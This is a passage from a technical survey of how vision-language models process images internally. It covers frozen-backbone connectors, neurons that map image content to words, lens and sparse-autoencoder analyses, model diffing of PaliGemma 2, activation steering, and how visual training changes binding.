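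It is less clear why the language model answered questions worse with BEiT's vectors than with no image at all. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the missing categories are the cause, but they did not control for the number of vectors per image, which was 196 for BEiT and only 2 for NF-ResNet. With BEiT, four examples and a question, each with an image, would add to the prompt nearly a thousand vectors that the language model could not use well.

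### Neurons that turn image content into words

If the connector translated images into words, its outputs should lie near the vectors of suitable words. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, using the BEiT version of the model. For 1,000 COCO images, they found the five words nearest to each visual token and scored how well those words fitted the image. The words scored 19.17, about the same as words near randomly chosen vectors (19.22) and below nouns from human captions (27.89).

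The connector's output was therefore no more readable than noise by this measure, yet the model wrote sensible captions. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for the translation deeper in the backbone, in the feed-forward networks. At each position, a feed-forward network adds

$$f = \sum_k A_k\, w_k$$

to the vector that passes through the layers. Each neuron $k$ has a fixed output direction $w_k$, and its activation $A_k$ sets how much of that direction the network adds. In a frozen model the image can change $A_k$ but not $w_k$. Whatever words $w_k$ makes more likely, it already made them more likely before the model received any images.

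They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by how much a small change in that activation would affect the caption's first noun. They then applied the output matrix to the neuron's output direction, $w_k$, to list the words the neuron promotes. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses in photographs and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Most of the top-scoring neurons are in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers. For about half of the top-scoring neurons, the output direction decoded mostly to English words. These words fitted the images almost as well as GPT-J's own captions did, scoring 23.43 against 23.62.

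Switching off up to 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers barely changed it. This shows that the model uses the top-scoring neurons to produce the noun. Random neurons are a weak baseline, though, because the ranking had selected neurons for their estimated effect on that noun. The meaning of the neurons' output directions is better evidence that the connector reuses computations from text. If the connector had merely found odd vectors with the right effect, there would be no particular reason for the part of a picture that shows a horse to activate a neuron that promotes "ponies".

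### Separate vectors, shared weights

Evidence from one unusual encoder and one language model is not enough to establish a general rule. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) studied several frozen language models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna used in LLaVA-1.5, with images, video and audio. In one setup, they trained a separate connector for each dataset. In another, they trained a single connector on LLaVA-1.5's instruction mixture, without the usual stage of training on captions.

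Visual and text vectors stayed far apart in both setups, so even in a working VLM, visual tokens do not become ordinary words. Shukor and Cord averaged the vectors of each kind and measured the cosine similarity between the averages, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between layers, the similarity was only about 0.1 with separate connectors and 0.15 with the shared one. Visual vectors were also longer (had larger norms) and changed much less from layer to layer than text vectors did.

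Image and text vectors are more alike inside a layer, where their similarity rose to 0.45 and 0.58 just after attention, before the layer adds its result back to the running total. Each layer normalises its inputs, which removes much of the difference in length, and then makes a small update. Shukor and Cord argue that this design lets a frozen model handle inputs very different from text, and gradually brings the image and text vectors closer together as they move through the layers.

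They also tested whether images and text rely on the same weights. For each task, they scored the weights with Wanda, a pruning method that uses each weight's size and the activity that reaches it, and kept the highest-scoring 70% or 50%. They measured the overlap between two sets of kept weights as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.69 between two visual question-answering tasks, and 0.65 between one of these tasks and plain caption text.

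These numbers need a baseline. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $q$ of the weights would have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}$$

which is 0.54 for 70% and 0.33 for 50%. Moreover, weight size counts towards the score for every task, so large weights tend to end up in every set whatever the input is. A better test is to prune the model for one task and run it on another. Keeping the weights selected for a question-answering task cost about 1 point of caption score, and swaps between images, audio and text also did little damage. Pruning by weight size alone worked considerably worse in a related test, which suggests that the inputs do activate overlapping parts of the network. The method could still miss a small group of weights that matter only for images.

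As the connector trained, visual and text vectors became more similar, benchmark scores rose, and hallucinations (descriptions of things that are not in the image) fell. Shukor and Cord conclude that poor alignment is the main cause of hallucination. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because almost everything about a connector improves as it trains. They found a similar pattern across variants of LLaVA-1.5, but those variants also differ in training data and connector design.

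### Using text features to describe visual tokens

Similarity scores measure how alike two sets of vectors are, but not what they have in common. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can give more detail, and a frozen backbone makes them easier to use because researchers can apply text-trained SAEs to images. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a VLM for this purpose in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*.

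Researchers connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, through one linear layer. They trained that layer on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. The resulting VLM was usable but limited. It correctly answered 73% of questions about whether an object was present, compared with 69% for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA-1.5. On GQA, a set of questions about the contents of photographs, it scored 40%, compared with 62% for LLaVA-1.5.

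The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection with one for each of Gemma's 26 layers. Venhoff and colleagues passed all 256 visual tokens of each image through them and measured three things at every layer:

- **Reconstruction error:** the squared distance between a visual token and the SAE's reconstruction of it, averaged over 5,000 examples.
- **Sparsity:** the fraction of the SAE's features that a visual token activates. Text activates few, so a high fraction suggests that the vector does not fit the dictionary well.
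- **Matching descriptions:** how often a strongly active feature has a description that fits the image. They discarded features that respond to too many inputs, took the three strongest that remained, and had GPT-4o compare their descriptions with the picture for 1,000 examples.

For comparison, Venhoff and colleagues ran text-only prompts that contained the answer. The error and the number of active features fell in the middle-to-late layers, while the rate of matching descriptions rose steeply. All three measures levelled off around layer 18. They conclude that visual tokens do not fit the language model's features in early layers and come to fit them only later.

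The matching descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because they connect particular text features to what the picture shows. The reconstruction error is harder to interpret because it grows with vector length. Doubling a vector's length quadruples the error even if the SAE captures the same share of the vector. Visual tokens in frozen models are often longer than text vectors, so some of the early error may reflect length rather than unfamiliar content. The SAEs also come from base Gemma, while the VLM uses the instruction-tuned version. The text-only comparison partly controls for this difference.

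An SAE may also fit visual tokens poorly at an early layer because those tokens resemble text at a different layer. Each SAE was trained on text at one layer, so it can only show whether a visual token resembles text at that layer.

### Why the logit lens can miss readable tokens

In *LatentLens*, Krojer and colleagues removed this restriction. They passed about 3 million short descriptions of image regions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through a language model and stored each word's vectors from eight layers. They then compared each visual token with all the stored vectors and listed the words whose vectors were most similar. A visual token in the first layer can therefore match a word's vector from the sixteenth.

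They tried this on nine VLMs, made by pairing each of three frozen language models with each of three frozen encoders and training only the connector on the detailed PixMo captions. They also tried it on six existing VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the image region. Averaged over all models and layers, it accepted 68% of visual tokens with this method, compared with 24% when the logit lens supplied the words and 32% when the words came from the input vocabulary.

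A visual token can look like nonsense through the logit lens for three reasons. First, the lens uses the output matrix, which fits vectors from the last layers and works poorly on earlier ones. In the early layers of the nine frozen models, fewer than 25% of visual tokens were readable this way. Second, the output matrix predicts the next word rather than the current one. For one patch in an image containing written text, the new method gave "couch" while the logit lens gave "potato", a sensible continuation. Third, the logit lens can list only single tokens, and the language model may split a word like "belfry" into three tokens.

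The tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer, did no better than the logit lens on visual tokens. This suggests that the mismatch between layers is not the whole problem.

At the input, visual tokens were often more similar to word vectors from layers 8 to 16 of the language model than to those from the input layer. By these later layers, a word's vector reflects its context. For example, the visual token for a clock on a tower resembles "clocks" in a phrase about a tower more than "clocks" on its own. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It could partly explain the poor early fit in Gemma, since an SAE trained on first-layer text would poorly fit vectors that resemble text from much later layers. But layers 8 to 16 are between a quarter and a little over half of the way through those models, whereas layer 18 of Gemma is about 70% of the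 way through. Nobody seems to have run both methods on the same VLM, which would show how much of this gap comes from the model and how much from the method.

The share of visual tokens that were readable by comparison with input words also varied widely between language models. It was 34% to 62% at the input of models built on OLMo, but below 20% at every layer of models built on Qwen2, even though the encoders and captions were the same. Schwettmann and colleagues' failure to find readable tokens in GPT-J may therefore be due as much to the language model and the choice of reference words as to anything about frozen VLMs in general.

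The 68% figure depends on a generous test. A word counts as a match if it names something in the marked region, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with human judges 84% of the time. The reference phrases all describe scenes and objects, so a few of them are likely to suit almost any photograph.

Visual tokens changed little across the layers, as Shukor and Cord had found. A pre-trained encoder has probably done most of the visual processing before the language model starts. But in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), visual tokens moved away from their starting values much earlier when the language model processed images without an encoder.

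### Frozen weights and caption data are separate factors

These models were trained on different data, so they can't all be treated as examples of what captions do. Merullo and colleagues trained on captions alone, Shukor and Cord trained their shared connector on instruction data alone, and Venhoff and colleagues trained on captions and then instructions. The Gemma result does not isolate the effect of caption training, because the analysis covers only the connector after both stages. Checking the connector after its caption stage would show whether the instruction data changed which layers alignment appears in.

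Krojer and colleagues varied the two factors separately, using OLMo with a CLIP encoder. The last column shows how many of a visual token's five closest words, on average, matched those in the original model.

| Change from the original model | Readable visual tokens | Closest words shared |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen backbone, long captions) | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 of 5 |
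| Linear connector | 72.1% | 2.1 of 5 |
| First sentence of each caption only | 69.8% | 1.8 of 5 |
| Backbone also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 of 5 |
| "Top" or "bottom" answers, backbone frozen | 38.1% | 0.0 of 5 |
| "Top" or "bottom" answers, backbone also trained | 42.1% | 0.0 of 5 |

In the last two rows, the model learned only to answer questions like "Where is the dog?" with "top" or "bottom". Training on this task halved the share of readable tokens, whereas unfreezing the backbone raised it by only 4 to 6 points. In this experiment, the training task mattered far more than freezing, which does not force the connector to produce word-like vectors. Captions encourage such vectors, probably because a caption requires the model to name many different things, while a one-word answer about position can work with a much narrower code.

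The 38% that remained readable may be partly due to chance, since none of the closest words matched those of the original model. The closest words also depend on the random seed. Two connectors trained on the same data with different seeds shared only half of their closest words, which were mostly related in meaning. Researchers who find different words in two VLMs therefore need to compare seeds before attributing the difference to training data.

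The experiment compares captions with an extremely narrow kind of question. Ordinary visual instruction data are far more varied, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture like LLaVA-1.5's would make visual tokens more or less readable than captions do.

### What the language model brings from text

The backbone can be reused this way only if it has already learned something useful. To study where such knowledge comes from, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on chosen kinds of text and then turned each into a VLM. The models had between 340 million and 13 billion parameters, and most comparisons used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens.

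Code, mathematics and academic writing helped most on questions that require reasoning about an image. Scores rose until such text made up about 75% of the training data. Text describing how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. The best mixture in a search over proportions had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

Varied web text worked best for basic perception, such as recognising objects and reading text in images, and especially for noticing small and medium-sized objects, but perception did not depend on any single kind of writing. It depended more on the vision encoder and on the later visual instruction data, and removing the perception questions from those data reduced it most. The benefit of reasoning text, by contrast, appeared with three different encoders. Han and colleagues therefore distinguish a reasoning prior, already present in the language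 model, from a more diffuse perception prior. The statistical support for this division is modest, since the correlation between scores within each group of tasks was only 0.33 to 0.37 across 105 models.

Text also had small effects on the final scores. In the search over proportions, average accuracy ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%, and every run used the same random seed, so it is hard to judge how much of that range is noise. In a larger test with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, a mixture designed with vision in mind scored 38.6%, compared with 37.3% for one designed for language. Some of the gain could come from better guessing, because a stronger language model can answer more questions without using the image.

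Han and colleagues kept the language model frozen while the connector learned from captions, but then fine-tuned the language model on visual and text-only instructions, so their models are not a pure test of the frozen case. Even so, their results complicate Shukor and Cord's argument that architecture is one of the main reasons frozen models can process images. Models with the same architecture did better or worse at visual tasks depending on the text they had learned from. Architecture may therefore explain why a language model can accept image vectors at all, but not how much it can do with them.

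### Does readable mean used?

As with a probe, decoding "black" from a visual token does not show that the model uses that information to answer a question about the colour of a car. A model can also use information that the lens misses. For example, the "top" or "bottom" model must distinguish objects to answer better than chance, but most of its visual tokens did not decode to suitable words.

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they found affect the VLM's behaviour, which *LatentLens* lists as an open limitation. The SAE results in Gemma are also descriptive, because Venhoff and colleagues showed which features visual tokens activate but did not switch any off to see whether the answers changed.

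Interventions give firmer evidence, but the results on frozen models are not fully consistent. Switching off neurons in GPT-J's feed-forward networks removed nouns from captions, yet Shukor and Cord skipped the feed-forward networks for many visual tokens and lost only a little accuracy. These results can both be true if the important processing happens early, because Shukor and Cord started skipping only from a chosen layer onwards. The models also differed, and BEiT's vectors may need more translation than those of an encoder trained on captions. Neo and colleagues' attention knockouts on LLaVA-1.5 show that the model draws on an object's tokens when naming it. However, LLaVA-1.5's backbone had been trained on images, and blocking a whole token removes everything in it, readable or not.

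A more direct test would remove only the part of the visual tokens that the lens decodes. A researcher could find the direction that makes the car's patches decode to "black", subtract it from those tokens, and ask the model for the colour again. If the answer changes, and subtracting a random direction of the same size does not change it, the model was using the information the lens decoded. If the model still answers "black", the word was present in the vector but the model did not need it to answer.

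## What visual instruction tuning changes inside the model

Most developers unfreeze the backbone for visual instruction tuning, so training can change its own computations as well as the vectors it receives.

### How the data are made

Liu and colleagues generated the training data for the original LLaVA with GPT-4, using it as a text-only model. In place of each COCO image, they gave it the human-written captions and a list of boxes, each with an object's name and coordinates. Following a few handwritten examples, GPT-4 produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions, and 77,000 questions that require some reasoning, with their answers.

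The answers can therefore contain only what came from the captions and boxes, plus whatever GPT-4 guessed. Boxes provide some details that captions leave out. If three boxes are labelled "dog", GPT-4 can write a question about the number of dogs even if no caption mentions the number. But boxes don't record colour, material or which way an object faces, so a question about the colour of a car has a reliable answer only if a caption mentions the colour.

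For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues kept these 158,000 examples and added existing question-answering datasets, which make up much of the 665,000-sample mixture. Most of the added answers are a word or a short phrase, so the right response to "What colour is the car?" could be "Black" or a full sentence. They resolved this ambiguity by adding a request for a single word or phrase to the short-answer questions. Like the length hint in Molmo's captions, this request gives the model information it could not have inferred from the image.

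Open mixtures have since become much larger. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 sources into 185 subsets with 24 million samples. Some developers also include a lot of text-only instructions or add reinforcement learning afterwards.

### What scoring only the answer rewards

In the earlier example of dogs on a beach, one caption in ten gave the number of dogs, so learning to count lowered the loss by an average of only 0.069 per caption. If the training example instead asks "How many dogs are there?", counting lowers the loss on that answer by the full 0.69. Asking about a detail can therefore make it worth learning even if captions rarely mention it.

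How much each detail matters still depends on the mixture. If only one question in ten is about number, the average reduction in loss falls back to 0.069. As with captions, the image also helps only where the answer is hard to predict from the text. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions about whether an object is present, a model that ignores the image but has learned this proportion has an average loss of 0.33. The image can then reduce the loss by at most 0.33, compared with 0.69 if the answers were evenly split.

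The loss rewards keeping image details available and selecting the one needed to answer the question. In LLaVA, the visual tokens can't attend to the question, so the selection happens at later token positions.

In PaliGemma, a Google model that joins the SigLIP image encoder to the Gemma language model, attention runs in both directions between image and question tokens, so the vector for a patch of car door can change when the question is about colour (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024). Versions without this two-way attention clearly performed worse after fine-tuning. A researcher who probes PaliGemma's visual tokens may therefore find traces of the question that cannot exist in LLaVA's.

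Beyer and colleagues also tried scoring the question as well as the answer, which requires the model to guess what someone would ask about an image. This clearly lowered average performance, although it could have provided a useful extra signal. The experiment concerns PaliGemma's long multimodal pre-training, which contains many questions and answers. It therefore supports answer-only scoring beyond LLaVA's dialogues, but it does not show what changed inside the model.

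### Finding the features that training altered

To identify what training changes inside a model, researchers need versions from before and after it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMDiff, a method that starts from the text-only backbone, and applies it to three VLMs: LLaVA-MORE, InternVL3.5-2B and the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma 2. PaliGemma 2 is the most useful here because Google released versions from two stages of its training.

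Batra and colleagues started from SAEs trained on the text-only backbone. For Gemma 2, these SAEs come from Gemma Scope, which Venhoff and colleagues also used, and have 16,384 features in each of the 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. Batra and colleagues continued training them on activations from the finished VLM as it processed 50,000 images with questions from VQAv2. Each feature started as its text-only version, so they could compare, for example, feature 387 in layer 9 before and after this training.

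They used only the activations at text tokens. These tokens can receive image information through attention, but their vectors stay close to those that the SAE learned from text. Training on visual tokens rotated the features far more in the early layers, which would have made the two dictionaries harder to match.

Next they looked for features that had changed direction. If $v_f$ is a feature's direction in the text-only SAE and $v'_f$ its direction after retraining, the measure is

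$$c_f = \frac{v_f \cdot v'_f}{\lVert v_f\rVert\,\lVert v'_f\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the direction stayed the same. They kept the quarter of features with the lowest values, then dropped those with almost no "visual energy". A feature's visual energy is its average squared activation while the model answers questions about images. About 20% of PaliGemma 2's features passed both filters.

To find features for spatial reasoning, they compared how often each feature fires on questions containing words like "left" and "behind" with how often it fires on VQAv2 questions in general. They kept features whose odds of firing were at least three times as high on the spatial questions and whose firing rate was at least 5 percentage points higher. For example, a feature that fires on 10% of tokens in spatial questions and 3% of tokens in general would pass, because its odds are about 3.6 times as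 high and its rate is 7 points higher. They then replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged" and discarded features that stopped firing. About 1,400 spatial features remained.

Finally, they removed one feature at a time. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they changed each vector $y$ to

$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

which deletes the part of $y$ that points along $v$. They did this at the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks and of the layer as a whole, in every layer, but only at text tokens. Deleting the direction at one place would not have been enough, because a later layer could write it back.

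In the Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) benchmark, a model judges whether a statement about the positions of objects in a photograph is true. Each feature was tested on the examples that activated it most. Removing the top ten features from PaliGemma 2, one at a time, lowered VSR accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points and VQAv2 accuracy by only 0.1. Removing random features from the same layers lowered VSR accuracy by 0.5 points.

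The filter for changed and visually active features was important. When Batra and colleagues selected features by firing rate alone, removing them lowered VSR accuracy by 15.1 points but also lowered VQAv2 accuracy by 25.9, so the model evidently needed those features to answer questions of any kind. The ten top-ranked features of an SAE trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE all fired on every spatial example, but removing them had almost no effect.

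### What the selected features respond to

"Changed" is a relative label, because there is always a lowest quarter of features, however little training has changed the model. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.88, which is still a fairly close match. When Batra and colleagues searched the whole text-only dictionary for each feature's best match, they classed 96.4% of the features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated and 0.2% as new. The filter had kept about 20% of all features, and only 3.6% of all features were rotated or new, so at least four fifths of those it kept were preserved by this measure.

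Some rotation also comes from the SAE rather than the VLM. Two SAEs trained on the same PaliGemma 2 activations with different random seeds had an average cosine of 0.93 between matching features, and about 16% of features fell below 0.9. The top ten features were more stable, at 0.98, so random variation is unlikely to explain why they differed from their text-only versions. The SAE training data switched to short questions about photographs, which may explain part of the difference.

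The preserved features suggest that multimodal training leaves most of the language model's feature directions in place. But the method favours this result, because every feature starts at its old direction and moves only if that improves the reconstruction. A dictionary with quite different features might be equally good.

It is less certain that the spatial features describe the image. With the question unchanged, replacing the photograph with plain grey lowered their average activation by only 8.3%, and replacing it with random noise lowered it by 13.2%. The same replacements lowered the activation of features selected on questions about text in images by 36.8% and 28.7%. The spatial features therefore respond mostly to something other than the particular picture.

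These features may represent what the question is about. The neutral prompts ruled out features that respond only to words like "left", but those prompts still asked about arrangement. Features that represent the question could affect accuracy without encoding the arrangement in the image, since a model that does not represent "behind" cannot check whether the cat is behind the laptop. This explanation would be consistent with a loss that rewards selecting the requested detail. A researcher could test it by copying a feature's activation between two photographs with opposite arrangements and seeing whether the answer reverses.

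### The same features before and after tuning

These steps compare a text-only model with a finished VLM, so they cover all of its multimodal training. To isolate the last stage, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from PaliGemma 2's pretrained checkpoint, pt-448, and from the later mix-448, which they describe as instruction-tuned. Both use images 448 pixels wide. The table gives the change in VSR accuracy in percentage points.

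| Relation linked to the feature | Pretrained | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.08 | −30.62 |
| Close to | −7.53 | −18.28 |
| Touching | −4.84 | −12.10 |
| Consists of | −2.86 | −11.43 |
| Ahead of | −10.26 | −10.26 |
| Left or right of | −4.64 | −9.60 |
| In, inside or on | −2.09 | −8.63 |
| Behind | +1.55 | −8.04 |
| Across | −2.08 | −7.58 |
| Facing | +3.27 | −6.86 |

The average drop from removing a feature grew from 3.2 points before tuning to 12.3 after. Excluding the first feature from the average, since it has by far the largest effect, the drop grew from 3.3 to 10.3. The effect of removing "ahead of" did not change. Removing "behind" or "facing" slightly helped the pretrained checkpoint but hurt the tuned one. Batra and colleagues conclude that tuning introduced these two behaviours and strengthened most of the others.

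However, the selection of features was biased toward the tuned model. The SAEs were trained on its activations, and the ten features are those whose removal hurt it most. Measurement noise alone makes the top features in such a ranking look more important to the tuned model than they are, but it doesn't similarly inflate their measured importance in the pretrained checkpoint.

A rough calculation suggests that noise explains only part of the 9.2-point gap between the checkpoints. The effects of removing random features had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If all 1,400 spatial features had no real effect and their scores varied by this amount, the ten lowest would still show an average drop of about 2.4 points.

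Selection can also bias the comparison when the effects are real. Two models might rely equally on spatial features, but on partly different ones. The features most important in one model would then have smaller effects in the other. The pretrained checkpoint could also store the same information in slightly different directions, which an SAE fitted to the tuned model would miss. A fairer comparison would also fit an SAE to the pretrained model, select features there, and measure their effects in both models. If those features also had larger effects after tuning, selection could not explain the difference.

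A low starting accuracy also limits how far a score can drop. On a balanced true-or-false test, a model that scores 55% can lose only about 5 points before it is guessing. Beyer and colleagues warn that PaliGemma's pretrained checkpoints are not ready for benchmarks, and those of PaliGemma 2 follow the same recipe. A small drop may therefore mean that the checkpoint could not yet do the test rather than that it lacked the feature. This cannot be true of every relation, because the drop for "ahead of" was 10.26.

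### What the pretrained checkpoint had already learned

The word "pretrained" might suggest a model that has learned only from captions, but PaliGemma 2 had already learned from many other kinds of data. Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma 2*, trained all its weights on 1 billion multimodal examples and then on another 50 million at the higher resolution. The tasks were those of the first PaliGemma, which Beyer and colleagues list in detail:

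- captions in over 100 languages, and captions for a marked region of an image
- transcriptions of the text in an image
- machine-generated questions and answers based on web captions
- template questions about which objects are present and how many there are
- the reverse task of writing a question for a given answer
- detecting objects and outlining their shapes

The pretrained checkpoint had therefore already practised answering questions, with only the answers scored, and had learned to locate objects. In detection, the model writes the edges of a box with special tokens that divide the image into 1,024 steps in each direction, which it can do only if it has usable information about where the object is. The later tuning probably did not introduce this information, but it may have taught the model to use it when judging a written statement.

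The later data also differ from LLaVA's. For the first PaliGemma, Beyer and colleagues made a "mix" checkpoint by training on several benchmark tasks at once, along with detailed captions and long answers. They say this is not instruction tuning but "a step in that direction". Google's *PaliGemma 2 model card* describes the newer mix model as fine-tuned on a mixture of academic tasks. *Introducing PaliGemma 2 mix* (Sanseviero and Steiner, 2025) presents it as a model people can use directly for common tasks. Hugging Face's *PaliGemma 2 Mix* calls the models "Instruction" models in its title, but says the family is meant mainly for fine-tuning, not for use as a versatile chat model.

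The comparison is therefore between a model already trained on questions and answers and a version tuned further on academic tasks. It provides little evidence about the effect of GPT-4's dialogues or the difference between captions and instructions. If the mixture contained many true-or-false statements about position, tuning may only have taught the model the format of the test.

It is also unclear which weights changed. The usual PaliGemma fine-tuning recipe updates the whole model, including the vision encoder, so a spatial feature in the backbone could have become more important because the encoder began supplying it with better input.

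### When a constant vector improves the answers

A further experiment by Batra and colleagues gives some idea of what the pretrained checkpoint was missing. They gave the tuned model correct and incorrect statements about images, averaged its activations for each group, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference vector to the activations of PaliGemma 2's base model at every text token, without changing any weights. This technique is called activation steering.

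For the ten spatial features, this raised VSR accuracy by an average of 9.0 points. Adding similar vectors in several layers increased the gain to 10.8 points, and including the feature's own SAE direction increased it to 12.6. A single SAE direction alone raised accuracy by only 2.6 points.

The added vectors are the same for every photograph, so they contain no information about where the cat is in a particular one. If they make the model's judgements more accurate, the base model may already have contained some of the information it needed. Alternatively, a vector computed from correct and incorrect statements may push the model towards answering "true" or "false". If most statements in a test set are true, a push towards "true" would raise accuracy even without the image. Measuring accuracy separately on true and false statements would show which explanation is right.

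Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering Alignment*, also found that adding vectors can reproduce some effects of fine-tuning. They grouped a model's internal vectors into concepts describable with words and example images, then compared these concepts before and after fine-tuning on narrower data. For each concept, they computed a shift vector, the average change in the activations associated with it. Adding this vector to the concept in the original model recovered much of the fine-tuned concept.

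Both methods describe change as movement along a fixed direction. MMDiff measures how much a direction affects the model's answers, while shift vectors show where a concept has moved. Both might miss a change in how the model combines information from different tokens, because a concept can keep its direction while the attention heads start copying it to a different token position.

### How visual training changes binding

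To answer a question about a red circle and a green triangle, a model has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers call this binding. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLMs can be better at binding than their text-only backbones, even when there is no image. On a text task of looking up facts in a long list, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, while its backbone, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.6%.

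They then built a small version of the problem, in which a 12-layer transformer read a list of coloured shapes and then a list assigning an item to each shape. For example, the first list might contain a red circle and a green triangle, and the second might assign item A to the circle and item B to the triangle. Asked about "red", the model had to find the circle and then item A.

Buzeta and colleagues first trained the model on text problems with up to eight objects, which it solved perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 37.2% on problems with more than eight. They then replaced the written list of coloured shapes with pictures, processed by a frozen vision encoder, and trained the model further. Finally, they trained it on a mixture of 80% text and 20% image problems, still with no more than eight objects. Its accuracy on the longer text problems rose to 69.5%, averaged over 12 runs with four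 random seeds and three encoders.

Pictures take up many more tokens than short descriptions, so the model might have improved just because it was trained on longer inputs. An experiment tested this by spreading out the text with noise tokens that the model could not attend to.

| Training | Accuracy with more than eight objects |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5% |
| Text, then images and text | 69.5% |
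| Text, then images and text, with noise tokens | 83.6% |

Longer inputs helped considerably, but images helped more, and the two gains partly added up.

Buzeta and colleagues used activation patching to test how the models solved the task. They made pairs of problems for which two strategies predict different answers. With positional binding, the model stores that "red" was in the first pair and retrieves the item linked to the first position. With symbolic binding, it retrieves the item linked to the content "red", regardless of position. The researchers copied activations from one problem into the other and recorded which strategy's prediction the answer matched. In the last layer, the text-only model was almost entirely positional, while the model trained on images was mainly symbolic. Noise tokens made the text-only model only slightly more symbolic.

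Attention knockouts and probes showed in more detail how the positional circuit works. The word "red" leads to a position in the list, and "circle" in the assignments leads separately to the same position. The model links the two through this shared position, without ever forming a combined representation of "red circle". Accordingly, a probe could read positions from the model's vectors but could hardly read the colour at the shape's token.

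Models trained on images began by copying the colour into the token for the shape. Some then used the colour to find the item and others used the shape, depending on the vision encoder and the random seed. Changing only the seed could therefore change the circuit, just as it changed the closest words in *LatentLens*.

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage the positional strategy because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, which leaves "the second object" without a fixed meaning, unlike "the red object". The noise-token experiment supports this explanation, since making text positions irregular produced a much weaker shift. But images also differ from the text in other ways, so a more direct test would use pictures in which the objects always appear in the same order. If the explanation is right, training on those pictures should leave the positional strategy in place.

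Full-sized models changed in the same direction. The table gives the ratio of symbolic to positional binding strength at the layer where patching had the greatest effect.

| Generation | Language model | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The text-only Qwen models were already more symbolic than positional, so visual training did not replace one strategy with another as it did in the small transformer. The first two differences are also small.

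Whether images caused the shift in Qwen is uncertain, because Qwen3-VL's long-context training could have improved retrieval from long lists without any images. This explanation does not apply to the small transformer, but its task is far simpler. A convincing test at full scale would continue training the same language model on the same amount of long text, with and without images.

These experiments also don't compare captions with instructions. The small model's image task is like visual question answering because a query decides which object matters, but Buzeta and colleagues did not train a version to describe the pictures instead. A complete caption of several coloured shapes also requires binding, so caption training might produce the same shift.

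A new binding strategy is compatible with the finding that 96% of PaliGemma 2's features survived multimodal training. The two findings come from different models, but both can be true of the same model. A feature for "red" can keep its direction while attention starts to copy it into the token for "circle". An SAE comparison focused on directions would then show little change, while a probe for colour at that token would show a large one.

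Visual training can weaken some text abilities. Buzeta and colleagues cite earlier work that found worse mathematical reasoning in some LLaVA-style models. Idefics2, another VLM, lost in-context learning ability after instruction tuning.

### Information that the model has but does not use

If tuning mainly teaches a model to use information it already has, models should sometimes answer wrongly even when they have the information. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) studied one such case in *Why Are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* The VLMs of the time, including LLaVA and GPT-4V, were far worse than CLIP at naming the object in a photograph. LLaVA's result was surprising because its vision encoder is CLIP.

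They considered how the models produced their answers, the training objective and the training data, and concluded that the data were the main cause. The VLM's internal vectors still contained the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the model could put it into words only after enough training examples. Its accuracy on a class was strongly correlated with how often that class had appeared in training.

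The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because common objects may be easier to recognise. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM on enough classification data, it matched state-of-the-art classifiers. Adding such data also improved its answers to more complex questions about the same kinds of object by 11.8%. We would expect this from the answer-only loss. If every answer about a photograph of an indigo bunting says only "bird", the model does not lower the loss by distinguishing the bunting from other birds, even if the encoder has already done so.

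Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for visual judgements in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They tested open VLMs on tasks such as estimating which of two points is nearer to the camera, or finding the same point in two images. They also solved the tasks using only the vision encoder's output. The encoders did much better than the complete VLMs, which performed close to chance.

Fu and colleagues found that the failure came mainly from the language model, which did not use the visual information effectively even though it remained easy to read throughout the VLM. The language model's answers also reflected biases it had learned from text. Two other likely causes, loss of visual information in the connector or backbone and confusing prompt wording, mattered less.

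A probe for depth could therefore be equally accurate before and after instruction tuning, even if only the tuned model answers questions about depth correctly.

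## How interleaved web documents are built and what they reward

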